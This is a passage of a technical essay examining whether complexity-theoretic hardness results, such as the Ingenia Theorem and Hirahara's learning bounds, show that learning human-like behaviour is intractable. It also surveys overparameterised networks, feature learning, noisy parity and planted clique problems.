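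Critics need to define a property without circular reference to the success of training, find it in real data, and prove that it makes learning tractable. Researchers defined community structure independently and measured it in industrial formulas, but it does not make satisfiability easy. Compositional sparsity does not exclude ciphers. The Random Hierarchy Model has a proof of learnability, but only for artificial data.

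*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula, with no adjustable parameters, for the exponent that relates loss to the amount of training data. The formula is derived from two statistics of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades as the distance between them grows. The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the amount of preceding text increases. The formula's predictions closely matched the results of training GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on two collections of text, TinyStories and WikiText.

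This result avoids that circularity, because the formula could have given the wrong exponent. It also accounts for context length, which is closer to the theorem's n than average loss is. But it predicts how much data a model needs, and gives no guarantee about the computation needed to train it. TinyStories is also a favourable test, since language models wrote the stories, so a neural network can certainly produce such text. WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, is more natural, but an encyclopedia records only a narrow range of what people do. A similar test for human behaviour would use pairs of situations and responses, and measure how much harder the responses become to predict as the situations get longer.

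## Which distributions a proof about human behaviour must cover

Guerzhoy argues that the Ingenia Theorem is not about natural data, and if he is right, the structure of natural data is irrelevant to it. He posted his objection in 2024, and it appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

### One letter for two distributions

The objection concerns the distribution D. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce their problem with D as the distribution of human behaviour, generated by the thinking of one person or a finite group of people. But their formal definition of AI-by-Learning mentions only "a way of sampling from a distribution D" and does not require D to have any connection to people. The proof uses this freedom by giving the learning method M samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, such as the encrypted shares from the bank vault.

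Suppose that D keeps its original meaning, and that M learns human behaviour well but nothing else. Suppose also that Ann and Bob can open the vault, so a short program predicts the secret bit and the right answer is "perfect". The procedure in the proof trains M 90 times on encrypted shares. M need not work on such data, so all 90 programs may only guess. The best score then stays near 50%, and the procedure wrongly answers "chance". A procedure that is sometimes wrong doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so M's existence doesn't contradict Hirahara's theorem.

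If D may instead be any distribution that a polynomial-time program can sample from, the proof can work. Guerzhoy objects that the problem is then simply to learn a tractable function from examples, so "AI-by-Learning" is the wrong name for it. Theorists have known since Valiant's work in 1984 that some tractable functions are unlearnable. The Ingenia Theorem does rely on a weaker assumption than the cryptographic results do, but that difference only concerns learning in general.

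### Every learner fails somewhere

Writing out the quantifiers makes the gap between the theorem and the conclusion about AI easiest to see. Let D* be the distribution of human behaviour.

*Proved:* for every polynomial-time learner M, there is some distribution D on which M fails.

*Needed:* every polynomial-time learner M fails on D*.

The proof shows that every learner M fails on some distribution D (∀M ∃D, M fails on D), but the conclusion requires every learner to fail on the distribution of human behaviour, D* (∀M, M fails on D*). No key opens every lock in a city, but each lock has a key that opens it. Similarly, some learner may succeed on human behaviour even if none succeeds on every distribution.

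The theorem does not identify the distribution on which a given learner fails, and that distribution may differ between learners. The cryptographic results are more specific, showing that every polynomial-time learner will almost certainly fail on a pseudorandom function whose key is picked at random.

This also affects the argument from idealised conditions. Van Rooij and colleagues present their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low standard to meet. Those conditions make the task easier, but Dr. Ingenia also needs a method that works on every distribution, which makes it harder. No developer needs such a method. Guerzhoy concludes that the result "is not a real bound". Similarly, a student might have unlimited time for an exam and a pass mark of 1%, but have to pass it in each of the world's 7,000 or so languages.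 Failing would not show how hard the exam is in one language.

### Image labels in place of behaviour

Guerzhoy supports the objection with a reductio ad absurdum. He takes each situation s to be a photograph from ImageNet and b to be the name of the object in it. The proof uses no fact about situations or behaviours beyond their format, so it would also show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable. Yet Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a neural network to do this in 2012. Guerzhoy infers that at least one of three things is true: the formal problem does not capture what it means for a particular task to be intractable, the proof is flawed, or the three researchers succeeded at an intractable task.

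Defenders of the theorem could try the last option. Intractability describes how the required time grows as the input gets larger, and ImageNet photographs have a limited size. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable when n is small.

A simpler example rules out this reply. Suppose the task is to learn to separate dark images from bright ones, where an image is dark if its average intensity is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A learner can compute each image's average and look for a cutoff that separates the two labels. If the cutoff can be any of 256 whole numbers, the standard sample bound gives (ln 256 + ln 100) / 0.05, so 204 images are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% probability. That number is the same for images of any size, and the time needed to average the pixels grows in proportion to their number. The task is therefore tractable for every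 n, but the same substitution would lead to the false conclusion that it is intractable.

The same difficulty arises for another hardness argument, made in the LessWrong post *computation complexity of agi design*. A reader commented that the post's reasoning would apply equally to programs for search, object recognition and chess, all of which exist, and asked what special property "what humans do" has that these tasks lack. A valid proof has to use such a property at some step.

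### Why a single target cannot be NP-hard

A proof that learning is NP-hard cannot deal with D* alone, because no single distribution can be NP-hard to learn.

Guerzhoy compares the theorem to a claim that one particular logical formula is intractable because satisfiability is NP-complete. But the formula might have only two variables in each clause, which would make its satisfiability easy to decide. The clause "a or b" means that if a is false, b must be true, so an algorithm can follow chains of such implications and check for contradictions.

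Only an infinite collection of questions can be NP-hard, so no individual formula is intractable, even a large and irregular one. Its answer is either yes or no, and a program that simply prints the right one finishes in a single step. A problem is tractable if a fast algorithm for it exists, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is.

The same reasoning applies to learning. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program of length at most K behaves in a sufficiently human-like way. A "learner" that ignores its samples and prints that program solves the learning problem for D* quickly. If the program were a trillion bits long, a machine that prints a billion bits a second would finish in about 17 minutes. This learner is no use to an engineer, who doesn't know which program to print, but a theorem that no tractable learner exists would have to rule it out.

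An infinite sequence, with one distribution for each length n, would not be enough either. A reduction has to translate every logical formula into a learning problem, and it could map formulas of a given size to only a polynomial number of distributions in the sequence. A polynomial-size circuit could then store one good program for each of these distributions and use them to decide every formula of that size. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, which most theorists think unlikely.

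A proof therefore requires a family of human-like distributions with a great many members at each length. The roughly eight billion people now alive are too few, because a learner could in principle store a program for each person and test every program against the samples in a long but constant time. The family would have to include people who could exist but do not, with other languages, memories and upbringings, and it would need a mathematical definition.

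### Defining "human-like"

Some members of the family would have obvious features in common. Guerzhoy points out that a distribution of human chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess, and that one involving photographs has to reflect the hierarchical structure of natural images. People are also unlikely to produce strings that break the syntax of their language. These facts rule out many distributions in advance, but they don't define the ones that remain.

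In his paper on scepticism about language models, Guerzhoy considers an extended Turing test. A system would pass if people, including experts who check its knowledge and reasoning, could not tell its language from a person's in any context. He expects some sceptics to reject this definition. The definition also refers to human judges, so a mathematician could not use it in a proof without a formal account of how they judge. He allows that researchers might be able to check a reduction empirically instead.

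The definition would not have to cover everyone's behaviour. A learner for the whole family of distributions must also work on any part of it, so it would be enough to define one group of distributions, show that a person could produce each of them, and encode a hard problem in the group. A larger family makes hardness easier to prove, but it increases the risk that no person could produce the hard distributions.

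### Tractable minds

Van Rooij and colleagues discuss only one general restriction on D, tractability. If the computations in people's heads take polynomial time, a polynomial-time program can sample from the distribution of human behaviour. Guerzhoy reports that the paper and its first author treat this as a significant limit.

The proof requires that all tractable behaviour could be human, but the limit is only that all human behaviour is tractable. A cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string that reveals nothing useful about the file, is tractable, but nobody has shown that one occurs naturally in human behaviour. A program that prints ungrammatical nonsense is also tractable, and people plainly do not talk that way.

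A defender might say instead that human behaviour is varied enough to be "almost" arbitrary. Guerzhoy would find a proof of this highly interesting, given a suitable definition of "almost", but he finds no such proof in the paper.

### People who follow algorithms

A more promising repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms by hand. Someone with Ann's and Bob's keys in a notebook could decrypt their shares and announce the secret bit. A notebook can hold any keys, so for every vault that a small group can open, there could be a person whose behaviour matches the samples in Hirahara's construction. This would supply the large family the proof requires.

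Guerzhoy has several objections to this kind of repair. People have limited working memory, so they usually write down intermediate steps. Training data that include those steps may make learning easier, and the learning problem may become unnatural without them. His extreme example is the one-time pad, in which the sender combines a message with a secret random string of the same length and never uses the string again. With the message 0110 and the pad 1011, the sender flips each bit of the message where the pad has a 1 and gets the ciphertext 1101. A learner that never sees the pads cannot predict the ciphertexts, but that is unsurprising, and we learn little about intelligence from it.

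AI-by-Learning guarantees that a successful program exists, so the one-time pad is not quite the right example. No program can predict the pad's output, however long it runs. The notebook meets the guarantee because a program that contains the keys can predict what its owner will say.

He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms, and suggests that they may use only known algorithms and close variants. If the training data contained Python code for every algorithm that people use, the learning problem would very likely be tractable. He acknowledges that nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general, but he thinks code probably already exists for any procedure a person works through that is complicated enough to hide its input. This is a good answer for hash functions, which have no secret part, but a weaker one for the notebook, because published decryption code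 does not include the keys.

The greatest difficulty, as with the cryptographic functions, is that such calculations would have to make up nearly all of a person's behaviour. If all responses are yes or no, a machine that guesses whenever the notebook is needed and otherwise matches people beats chance by at least 0.01 unless more than 98% of situations call for the notebook.

A defender of the argument could give up the claim about human behaviour as a whole and prove that one part of that behaviour is unlearnable. Guerzhoy replies that the part would have to be interesting in itself, since anyone can make learning impossible by choosing the data adversarially. Decrypting messages with a private notebook does not qualify, because other people can't predict that behaviour either.

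### No Free Lunch

Some people draw a similar conclusion from the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Suppose there are ten inputs, each with a label of 0 or 1, and the learner has seen the labels of eight. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one. Its average accuracy on these two inputs is therefore 50%, the same as a coin flip.

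This average gives equal weight to every labelling, and almost all labellings have no pattern. For inputs of 20 bits, there are 2^1,048,576 possible labellings, but programs 1,000 bits long can compute at most 2^1000 of them. A learner could do very well on all of those and hardly change the average. The lecture notes *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* list the claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible as a common misreading of the theorem.

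The Ingenia Theorem is not open to quite the same criticism. It is about cases in which a short program fits the data, so it already excludes most patternless labellings, and the obstacle it describes is computing time. It also covers learners with every possible inductive bias, and Guerzhoy accepts that inductive bias is not directly a problem for the existing proof.

A learner's built-in preferences would be a problem for a proof repaired to cover only human-like distributions. As the family of distributions becomes narrower and more human, a learner can assume more about it. Convolutional networks, for example, are easy to train on photographs partly because their design suits the structure of images. A repaired proof would have to show that no built-in preference makes human behaviour learnable. In the extreme case, a learner's bias is so strong that it prints one fixed program and needs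 no data.

Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find a good bias for human-like behaviour, but says that nobody has proved mathematically that they won't. He follows David Hume in treating the success of induction as a contingent fact about the universe. A critic of AI who argues that learning can't succeed in this universe therefore has to give evidence about the universe.

### Generality and the burden of proof

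Van Rooij and colleagues appear not to have published a reply to these objections, but their paper suggests one. If human thought is as general as they claim, and the situations it deals with have no fixed maximum size, then labelling photographs is a poor stand-in for human behaviour, and a method that learns to label photographs well may be hopeless at learning to behave like a human.

This is a good reason to expect human behaviour to be much harder to learn than image labels, but it does not repair the proof. A single rule can cover an unlimited range of situations, as the rules for long addition do: they fit on one page and work for numbers of any length. Even a person who can follow any instructions may be applying one rule, "do what the instructions say". An interpreter for a programming language does something similar, and it can be a program of modest size. The hardness in the theorem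 comes instead from the enormous number of rules that might have produced the samples.

To apply the vault example to human behaviour, defenders would have to show that people's responses depend on hidden information that varies as freely as the vault's keys. Personal memories, the obvious candidate, differ between people and are mostly unrecorded, but a few facts about someone's past often help predict what they will do, which isn't true of keys.

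Another weakness of the appeal to unlimited situations is that people deal only with situations of limited size. In the LessWrong discussion, the reader noted that an NP-complete problem can be easy for all but extremely large cases. The reply in *computation complexity of agi design* agreed that general intelligence could have exponential complexity while human-level intelligence remained feasible.

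Van Rooij and colleagues demand that anyone who calls human-like AI inevitable produce a tractable procedure that provably finds it. This demand depends less on the theorem. If the theorem does not apply to human behaviour, it no longer shows that such a procedure is impossible, but nobody has produced one. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable, and says that neither he nor van Rooij and colleagues have shown whether learning from human behaviour is tractable.

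However, a mathematical guarantee is a demanding standard for a prediction about engineering, as the history of the simplex method illustrates. A developer who expects to succeed without such a proof may be overconfident, but that expectation contradicts no theorem.

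## Whether a larger model escapes the hardness

Even if human behaviour belonged to a family of distributions that is hard to learn, an engineer might avoid the difficulty by training a model much larger than the task needs. The NP-hardness proofs for learning restrict either the form or the length of the learner's answer, and some of them fail when the restriction is relaxed.

### Three lists of conditions

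The earlier rule for poisonous mushrooms, which joins two lists of conditions with "or", is the smallest case of a 1988 result. In *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, Pitt and Valiant proved that no feasible method can learn such rules in their own form unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP. The version with three lists is called a 3-term DNF (for "disjunctive normal form"), and it outputs yes when every condition in at least one list holds.

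The difficulty comes from map colouring. For a map of 100 countries, each country has a variable that is 0 or 1. Each country has one positive example, in which its own variable is 0 and the other 99 are 1. Each pair of neighbours has one negative example, in which their two variables are 0 and the other 98 are 1.

Suppose someone has coloured the map red, green and blue so that no neighbours match. The first list requires a 1 for every country that is not red. It accepts the example of each red country and rejects the example of each pair of neighbours, because at least one of the two is not red. If the other two lists follow the same rule for green and blue, the three together fit all the examples.

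If three lists fit the examples, we can colour each country according to a list that accepts its example. If two neighbours shared a list, that list could not mention either of their variables, since each variable is 0 in one country's example and 1 in the other's. The list would then also accept the negative example for the pair, so it would not fit. Any learner that finds three lists that fit has therefore coloured the map.

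A learner that may answer in another form can fit the examples without colouring the map. For each border, it can write the condition "the first country has a 1 or the second country has a 1". Every positive example satisfies all these conditions, because it contains only one 0, and every negative example violates one of them. The conditions fit even if the map has no three-colouring, so finding them does not help to decide whether one exists, which is the hard problem.

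The conversion used earlier for the mushroom rule works for any 3-term DNF. It joins one condition from each list with "or" and requires every such combination to hold. The result is a 3-CNF, for "conjunctive normal form", and the striking-out method can find one.

With 100 variables there are 200 possible conditions, so there are 200³, or 8 million, candidate combinations. Learning a 3-CNF therefore requires more data. There are at most 3³⁰⁰ rules with three lists, so the standard sample bound gives (300 ln 3 + ln 100) / 0.05, or about 6,700 samples for an error of 5% and a failure chance of 1%. A 3-CNF can contain any subset of the 8 million combinations, so the bound for this class is (8,000,000 ln 2 + ln 100) / 0.05, or about 111 million samples.

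Checking every combination against every sample takes about 9 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about ten days at a billion steps a second. Trying all the three-list rules one by one could take 10¹⁴³ trials. Removing duplicate and trivial combinations leaves about 1.3 million, which reduces the number of samples needed to 18 million and the time to under seven hours. The learner still needs thousands of times as much data as the bound for three lists requires, and its answer may contain over a million combinations, while the original rule has at most 300 conditions.

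### Networks with spare units

Extra size can help neural networks in the same way. Blum and Rivest's training sets are hard for a network with two hidden units but easy for a network with one hidden unit per element of the underlying puzzle. Each unit can reject its own element's negative example and accept everything else, so the larger network fits the data whether or not the puzzle has a solution. Other data would be hard for a network of that size, but the engineer could enlarge it again.

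In 2014, Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir tested whether extra units help ordinary training on data not designed to be hard. They labelled random inputs with one network, then trained new networks on those examples by gradient descent. A new network of the same size as the original did not find a good fit, although one existed. Networks several times larger, trained the same way, reached a much lower error.

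Livni and colleagues also proved that training is easy when a hidden layer has at least as many units as there are examples. The learner can then set the earlier weights at random and find the output weights by solving a system of linear equations. But such a network can fit any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict new samples well. The 2014 experiments are more encouraging because moderately larger networks were enough, but the same may not hold for other data.

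### Why very wide networks can fit their data

A series of proofs that began in 2018 explains how gradient descent can find a perfect fit in a sufficiently wide network. Suppose that f(x; w) is the network's output for input x when its weights are w, and that w₀ is the random starting point. For small changes in the weights,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀) · (w − w₀)

where ∇f(x; w₀) lists how strongly the output responds to each weight at the start. The right-hand side is a linear function of w. Its squared error over the training examples is therefore shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys in which gradient descent could get stuck.

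The approximation is good only if the weights stay close to w₀. They do in a very wide network, because tiny changes to a great many weights are enough to produce the desired outputs. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that as the width goes to infinity, training becomes equivalent to a kernel method, an older technique that compares inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. They named this measure the neural tangent kernel.

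Simon Du and colleagues then proved that gradient descent brings the training error of a finite-width ReLU network with one hidden layer to zero if the layer is wide enough and no two inputs are multiples of each other. Their bound on the width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples. For 1,000 examples, it is about 10¹⁸ units, ignoring constants. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, Yuanzhi Li and Zhao Song extended the approach to networks with many layers, again with a width polynomial in the number of examples. Later proofs require far fewer units.

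These theorems are consistent with the NP-hardness of training because they let the network grow with the data. They apply to arbitrary labels, so they too concern fitting the examples rather than predicting new ones. The proofs also need networks large enough to fit every example exactly, which is unlike the training of a large language model. Chinchilla, for example, had 70 billion weights, or one for every 20 training tokens.

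The greatest limitation is that the network's features, the quantities its hidden units compute from the input, barely change during training. The network only learns how to combine the features it started with, which can take an enormous amount of data. If the inputs are d independent random numbers and the target is a polynomial of degree p, such as a sum of products of p inputs, a kernel method needs on the order of dᵖ samples. With 1,000 inputs and degree 4, that is a trillion samples, even if only two of the inputs affect the output.

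### Proofs about networks that learn features

A network can do much better on such a target if its hidden units come to respond mainly to the inputs that matter. Alex Damian, Jason Lee and Mahdi Soltanolkotabi proved in 2022 that gradient descent can make this happen. If a polynomial of degree p in d inputs depends on only r directions in the input space, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of d²r + drᵖ samples. For 1,000 inputs, two relevant directions and degree 4, this is about 2 million samples instead of a trillion, ignoring constants in both cases.

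The proof assumes Gaussian inputs and a modified form of gradient descent. It also requires every relevant direction to show up in the target's average curvature, so that the first training step can detect it. A product of three different inputs doesn't meet this requirement, because its average curvature is zero.

Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz studied what happens without a trace of this kind. They found that staircase functions, whose terms add one new input at a time, are almost exactly the functions of a few inputs that a wide two-layer network can learn from a number of samples proportional to d, the total number of inputs. Their later work suggests that training time grows roughly as dᵏ when a term introduces k new inputs at once. With 100 inputs and a term that introduces ten of them, training would take about 10²⁰ steps. Making the network wider does not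 remove this difficulty, because the gradient contains almost no information about which ten inputs to combine.

More general results cover infinitely wide networks whose features change during training. In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved that, under certain conditions, if training such a network converges, it reaches the lowest possible error. But their theorem gives no bound on the training time or on how wide a finite network must be.

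The 2026 proof about random hierarchies goes further by covering features that build on one another over several layers. Like the results for polynomials and staircases, it applies to a particular family of targets. If the cryptographic assumptions from earlier sections hold, no guarantee can cover every target that a small network can compute. So the theory explains why size and feature learning help in some cases, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of them.

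### The limit K in the 2024 theorem

The Ingenia Theorem allows programs of any form up to length K, and Dr. Ingenia can raise that limit to K′ by buying more memory. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that engineers who claim they can create AGI by machine learning implicitly assume that their approach works for larger and larger K′.

The theorem covers every value of K′, in that each limit has its own hard distributions. But the proof constructs those distributions to suit the limit, and human behaviour does not become more complicated when an engineer uses a larger computer.

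In the bank vault example, a program with room for only two 10,000-bit keys can predict the secret bit only if two employees can open the vault. But if there are 100 employees, a program of slightly over a million bits has room for all their keys. It can predict the bit perfectly even if the vault needs 50 people, so its success doesn't show how small a group can open the vault. Such a program is also easy to find from the samples with standard algebra.

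Hirahara's theorem leaves the learner a little spare room without losing its force. If the shortest perfect program has length s, the problem is still NP-hard when the learner may answer with a program of length up to

s · n^(1/(log log n)^c)

for some constant c, where n is the length of the input. The extra factor eventually exceeds any fixed number, but it grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. For inputs of a million bits, it is about 25 if c = 1 and about 2 if c = 2, taking logarithms to base 2.

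Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program with adequate human-like behaviour takes up 10 gigabytes. With c = 1, the factor of 25 means the hardness result would cover programs of up to about 250 gigabytes. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, well outside this range. Nobody knows the length of the shortest human-like program, and an asymptotic theorem does not fix the boundary at any particular n, but the example shows how limited a range of program sizes the proof covers.

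An engineer can take advantage of this without knowing s by starting with a small limit and doubling it until training succeeds. She does not need the kind of method that the proof of the Ingenia Theorem requires, which must work even when the limit leaves almost no slack.

### The distance to unlimited size

Hirahara describes his result as "somewhat close" to improper learning, in which the answer may be any program that runs in polynomial time. If he could raise the factor to 1.01 × n, he would rule out Heuristica, a hypothetical world in which P and NP differ but every problem in NP is easy on average. That would be a major advance, since it would show that worst-case hardness in NP implies average-case hardness.

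The factor n matters because a program of length about s × n can store s complete training inputs. Hirahara shows that in Heuristica, a learner could produce a program that stores about s samples and uses them to predict new labels slightly better than chance. Learning with programs of that length would therefore be feasible in Heuristica, so a proof that such learning is NP-hard would show that Heuristica does not exist. In the 10-gigabyte example, the corresponding program would be 10 million gigabytes.

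Hirahara expects reaching this point to require a different kind of argument. His proof shows that short programs fail even with unlimited running time, so it doesn't use the fact that a learner's answer has to run quickly. He considers a factor just below n a more modest goal.

Theorists have since extended the result in two directions, one of which is to logic circuits. Hirahara measured the length of programs, but van Rooij and colleagues also allow Dr. Ingenia to work with circuits, whose size is the number of gates. In *Witness Encryption and NP-Hardness of Learning*, Goldberg and Kabanets proved NP-hardness for circuits, with a factor of the same form.

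Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, proved that it is NP-hard for a learner to estimate the length of the shortest program that is right on most samples, even to within a factor of nearly ℓ. Here ℓ is roughly the number of bits of advice that an unlimited computer would need, in addition to random bits, to generate a sample. If the input is a random string and the label is one bit, ℓ is 1, however complicated the labelling rule.

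Their proof relies on a generalised version of the vault problem, with many vaults and at most ℓ names in the rule for each. Once the allowed factor is a large enough multiple of ℓ, this version is unlikely to be NP-hard, because that would put NP inside the complexity class coAM, and most theorists think coAM does not contain NP. The vault method has therefore almost reached its limit, and a proof that allows a much larger factor will need another source of hardness.

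The Ingenia Theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues prove it, does not apply to an engineer who allows a sufficiently large program. This removes one reason to think her task is impossible, but it does not give her a method for doing it. Defenders of the theorem could restore the conclusion for programs of any feasible size by assuming that secure cryptography exists, but they would then lose the theorem's main advantage over the older results, which is that it relies on a weaker assumption.

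### Hardness for every form of answer

*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that results that hold whatever form the answer takes generally depend on these stronger, average-case assumptions. Goldberg and Kabanets found a close connection between the two kinds of hardness. The connection uses witness encryption, a proposed technique for locking a message with a puzzle instead of a key. Anyone with a solution can read the message, but if the puzzle has no solution, no feasible procedure can learn anything about the message.

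Witness encryption can turn a puzzle into a learning problem by using the puzzle to encrypt random secret bits. Each ciphertext is an input, and the bit it encrypts is the label. If the puzzle has a solution, a short program that contains the solution predicts every label. If it has none, no program of polynomial size does noticeably better than a coin flip. In the vault construction, a large enough program can hold everybody's keys, but an unsolvable puzzle has no solution to hold, so extra length does not help. If witness encryption is possible for every puzzle in NP, improper learning is NP-hard.

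Conversely, a sufficiently direct proof that improper learning is NP-hard would provide a method of witness encryption. Cryptographers have several candidate constructions of witness encryption, but these, like the rest of cryptography, depend on unproved assumptions.

Goldberg and Kabanets proved one result of this kind without a cryptographic assumption. It concerns programs that can look up any part of their input without reading the rest. Each input includes a long random table that these programs do not have time to read in full. The result leaves open what happens when the learner's program can read its whole input, as neural networks ordinarily do.

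Most strings are not valid ciphertexts, so they never occur as inputs in these problems. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) proved in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* that improper learning can be NP-hard even without such unusual inputs, when every string of the given length occurs. They assume that a strong form of program scrambling, called indistinguishability obfuscation, exists and that no system for proving logical formulas is close to the best possible. They consider a proof without such assumptions "currently out of reach".

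A larger model can do little with a function of this kind except memorise answers. For example, if a pseudorandom function maps 128-bit inputs to a one-bit output, a million gigabytes of stored answers would cover about one input in 4 × 10²², and the model would still be guessing on the rest.

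## Tasks where the data suffice but the computation does not

A rule can be hard to find even if nobody designed it as a cipher. In the hidden parity problem, each input is a string of 100 random bits, and the same ten bits always determine the label. The label is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner knows all of this except which ten bits matter.

There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten bits from 100. A wrong choice predicts the label of a random example correctly half the time, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 44 examples, about one wrong choice is left on average, and after 51 the chance that any are left is below 1%. But a learner that tested the choices one at a time might have to try all 17 trillion. With 20 relevant bits among 200, the number of examples needed only doubles, to about 90, while the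 number of choices rises to 1.6 × 10²⁷.

### Equations with wrong answers

If every label is correct, linear algebra provides a shortcut. Let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is relevant and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives an equation in these unknowns, in which all that matters is whether the sum is odd or even. Suppose there are three bits, and the inputs 110, 011 and 111 have the labels 1, 1 and 0. The equations are

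s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

The left-hand sides of the first and third equations differ only by s₃, and their right-hand sides differ, so s₃ = 1. The second equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so bits 1 and 3 are relevant. With 100 bits, the equations from 110 random examples have a single solution with probability 99.9%, and a computer can find it in about a million steps.

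Suppose that a tenth of the labels are wrong. By a standard formula in information theory, about 83 examples then contain as much information as 44 clean ones, so the learner still needs only a modest amount of data. But the shortcut combines many equations, and one wrong label can make the solution wrong. The learner could pick 110 examples at random, solve the equations, check the solution on other examples, and try again if it fails. All 110 labels are right about once in 108,000 tries. A computer could do that many tries in a couple of minutes, but with 1,000 bits and 1,010 examples it would need about 10⁴⁶.

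Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found the classic improvement on exhaustive search. Their method looks for pairs of examples that agree on a block of bits and adds them, which cancels the block. Repeating this leaves equations with very few unknowns. Each addition increases the noise, since the sum of two labels that are each wrong 10% of the time is wrong 18% of the time. For n bits, the method takes roughly 2^(n/log n) steps instead of 2ⁿ, ignoring constants in the exponent, and needs a similar number of examples. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method, and *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still assumes that none exists.

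When only k of the n bits are relevant, a learner can try every set of k bits in about nᵏ steps. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, report a widespread belief that no algorithm can avoid an exponent proportional to k when the data are noisy. The running time is still polynomial in n for any fixed k, so the problem is intractable in the technical sense only if k grows with n.

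### Hidden groups and sparse patterns

Similar gaps appear in problems closer to ordinary data analysis. One is the planted clique problem. In a network of a million people, a coin flip decides whether each pair are friends. Groups whose members are all friends with one another arise by chance, but the largest such group among n people has about 2 log₂ n members, which is about 40 here. Someone then secretly picks 76 people and makes them all friends with one another. The task is to find this group.

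A group of 76 is too large to be a coincidence, so the network contains enough information to identify it. A search through all groups of 41 people would reveal it, but there are about 3 × 10¹⁹⁶ of them. Counting friends doesn't help either, because each person in this network has about 500,000 friends, typically give or take 500, and belonging to the clique adds only 38. Members of a clique of 10,000 would each have 5,000 extra friends, which would be easy to detect.

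Cleverer methods, such as those using the eigenvectors of the table of friendships, find cliques of about √n members, which is 1,000 here. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (Kunisky and Mao, 2026) presents faster methods for cliques that are a fixed fraction of √n, but the running time still grows by a factor of roughly n each time the clique halves in size. For the group of 76, the paper's bound is around 10²⁵ steps, ignoring constants. If the clique grows more slowly than √n, no known polynomial-time method finds it.

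Sparse principal component analysis, which finds a few variables that vary together within a much larger set, has a comparable gap. Suppose that 20 genes out of 20,000 tend to be active at the same time. For k such genes out of p, the number of patients needed to detect the pattern is proportional to k log p, while the known fast methods need a number proportional to k² log p. Ignoring constants, that is about 200 patients versus 4,000 in this example. Quentin Berthet and Philippe Rigollet proved in 2013 that a fast method that substantially narrowed this gap would also detect planted cliques in the range that theorists believe is hard.

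### Evidence in place of proof

All these problems have random inputs, so they are not open to the objection that a worst-case theorem may concern only contrived cases. But nobody has proved them hard, even assuming that P and NP differ. Theorists rely instead on reductions like Berthet and Rigollet's, and on proofs that large families of algorithms fail.

Kunisky and Mao list several other problems that researchers have connected to planted clique by reductions, including detecting communities in networks. *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (November 2026) bases an encryption scheme on planted clique and a problem related to noisy parity. A fast algorithm for planted clique would undermine all this work. The main reason to think no such algorithm exists is that decades of effort have not produced one.

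Michael Kearns devised the statistical query model, in which theorists can prove more. The learner never sees individual examples. Each query returns an approximate average over them, such as how often bit 7 equals the label. Many standard learning methods need only such averages. But the averages reveal almost nothing about a hidden parity, because a guess with nine of the ten bits right matches the labels exactly half the time, the same as a guess with none right. A learner in this model therefore needs on the order of nᵏ queries to find the parity, although about k log n examples are enough to determine it.

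Gradient descent has a similar weakness because it follows an average over examples. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, cite a bound on how much the average gradient can depend on the hidden rule. If there are N equally likely parities, the gradient's variance across them is at most F²/N, where F is an upper limit on the size of the network's gradients. With 1.7 × 10¹³ parities, the typical difference is at most 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ × F. The sampling error of an average shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so a learner would need on the order of 10¹³ examples to measure a difference that small.

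However, these arguments also apply to parities without noise, which are easy to learn using linear algebra. A task that is intractable in the statistical query model may therefore still be tractable with other methods.

Low-degree polynomials provide another test of whether a problem is computationally hard. In a network of friends, the number of friendships is a polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of the friendship table, and the number of triangles is a polynomial of degree 3. Samuel Hopkins conjectured in 2018 that if polynomials of degree slightly above log n cannot separate structured data from noise, then no polynomial-time algorithm can, provided the data are symmetric and somewhat noisy. The conjecture's predictions matched the best known algorithms for many problems.

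*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, July 2026) disproved the standard form of this conjecture. The friendships in Mao's networks follow a hidden algebraic formula, but any small set of them looks exactly like independent coin flips, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect the formula. Mao's test multiplies selected entries of the table together, arranges the products in a matrix, and checks whether its columns are linearly dependent. It detects the formula in about n² steps, even after noise has replaced a small share of the friendships. Mao reached the construction in discussions with GPT 5.6 and used GPT 6 to speed up the test.

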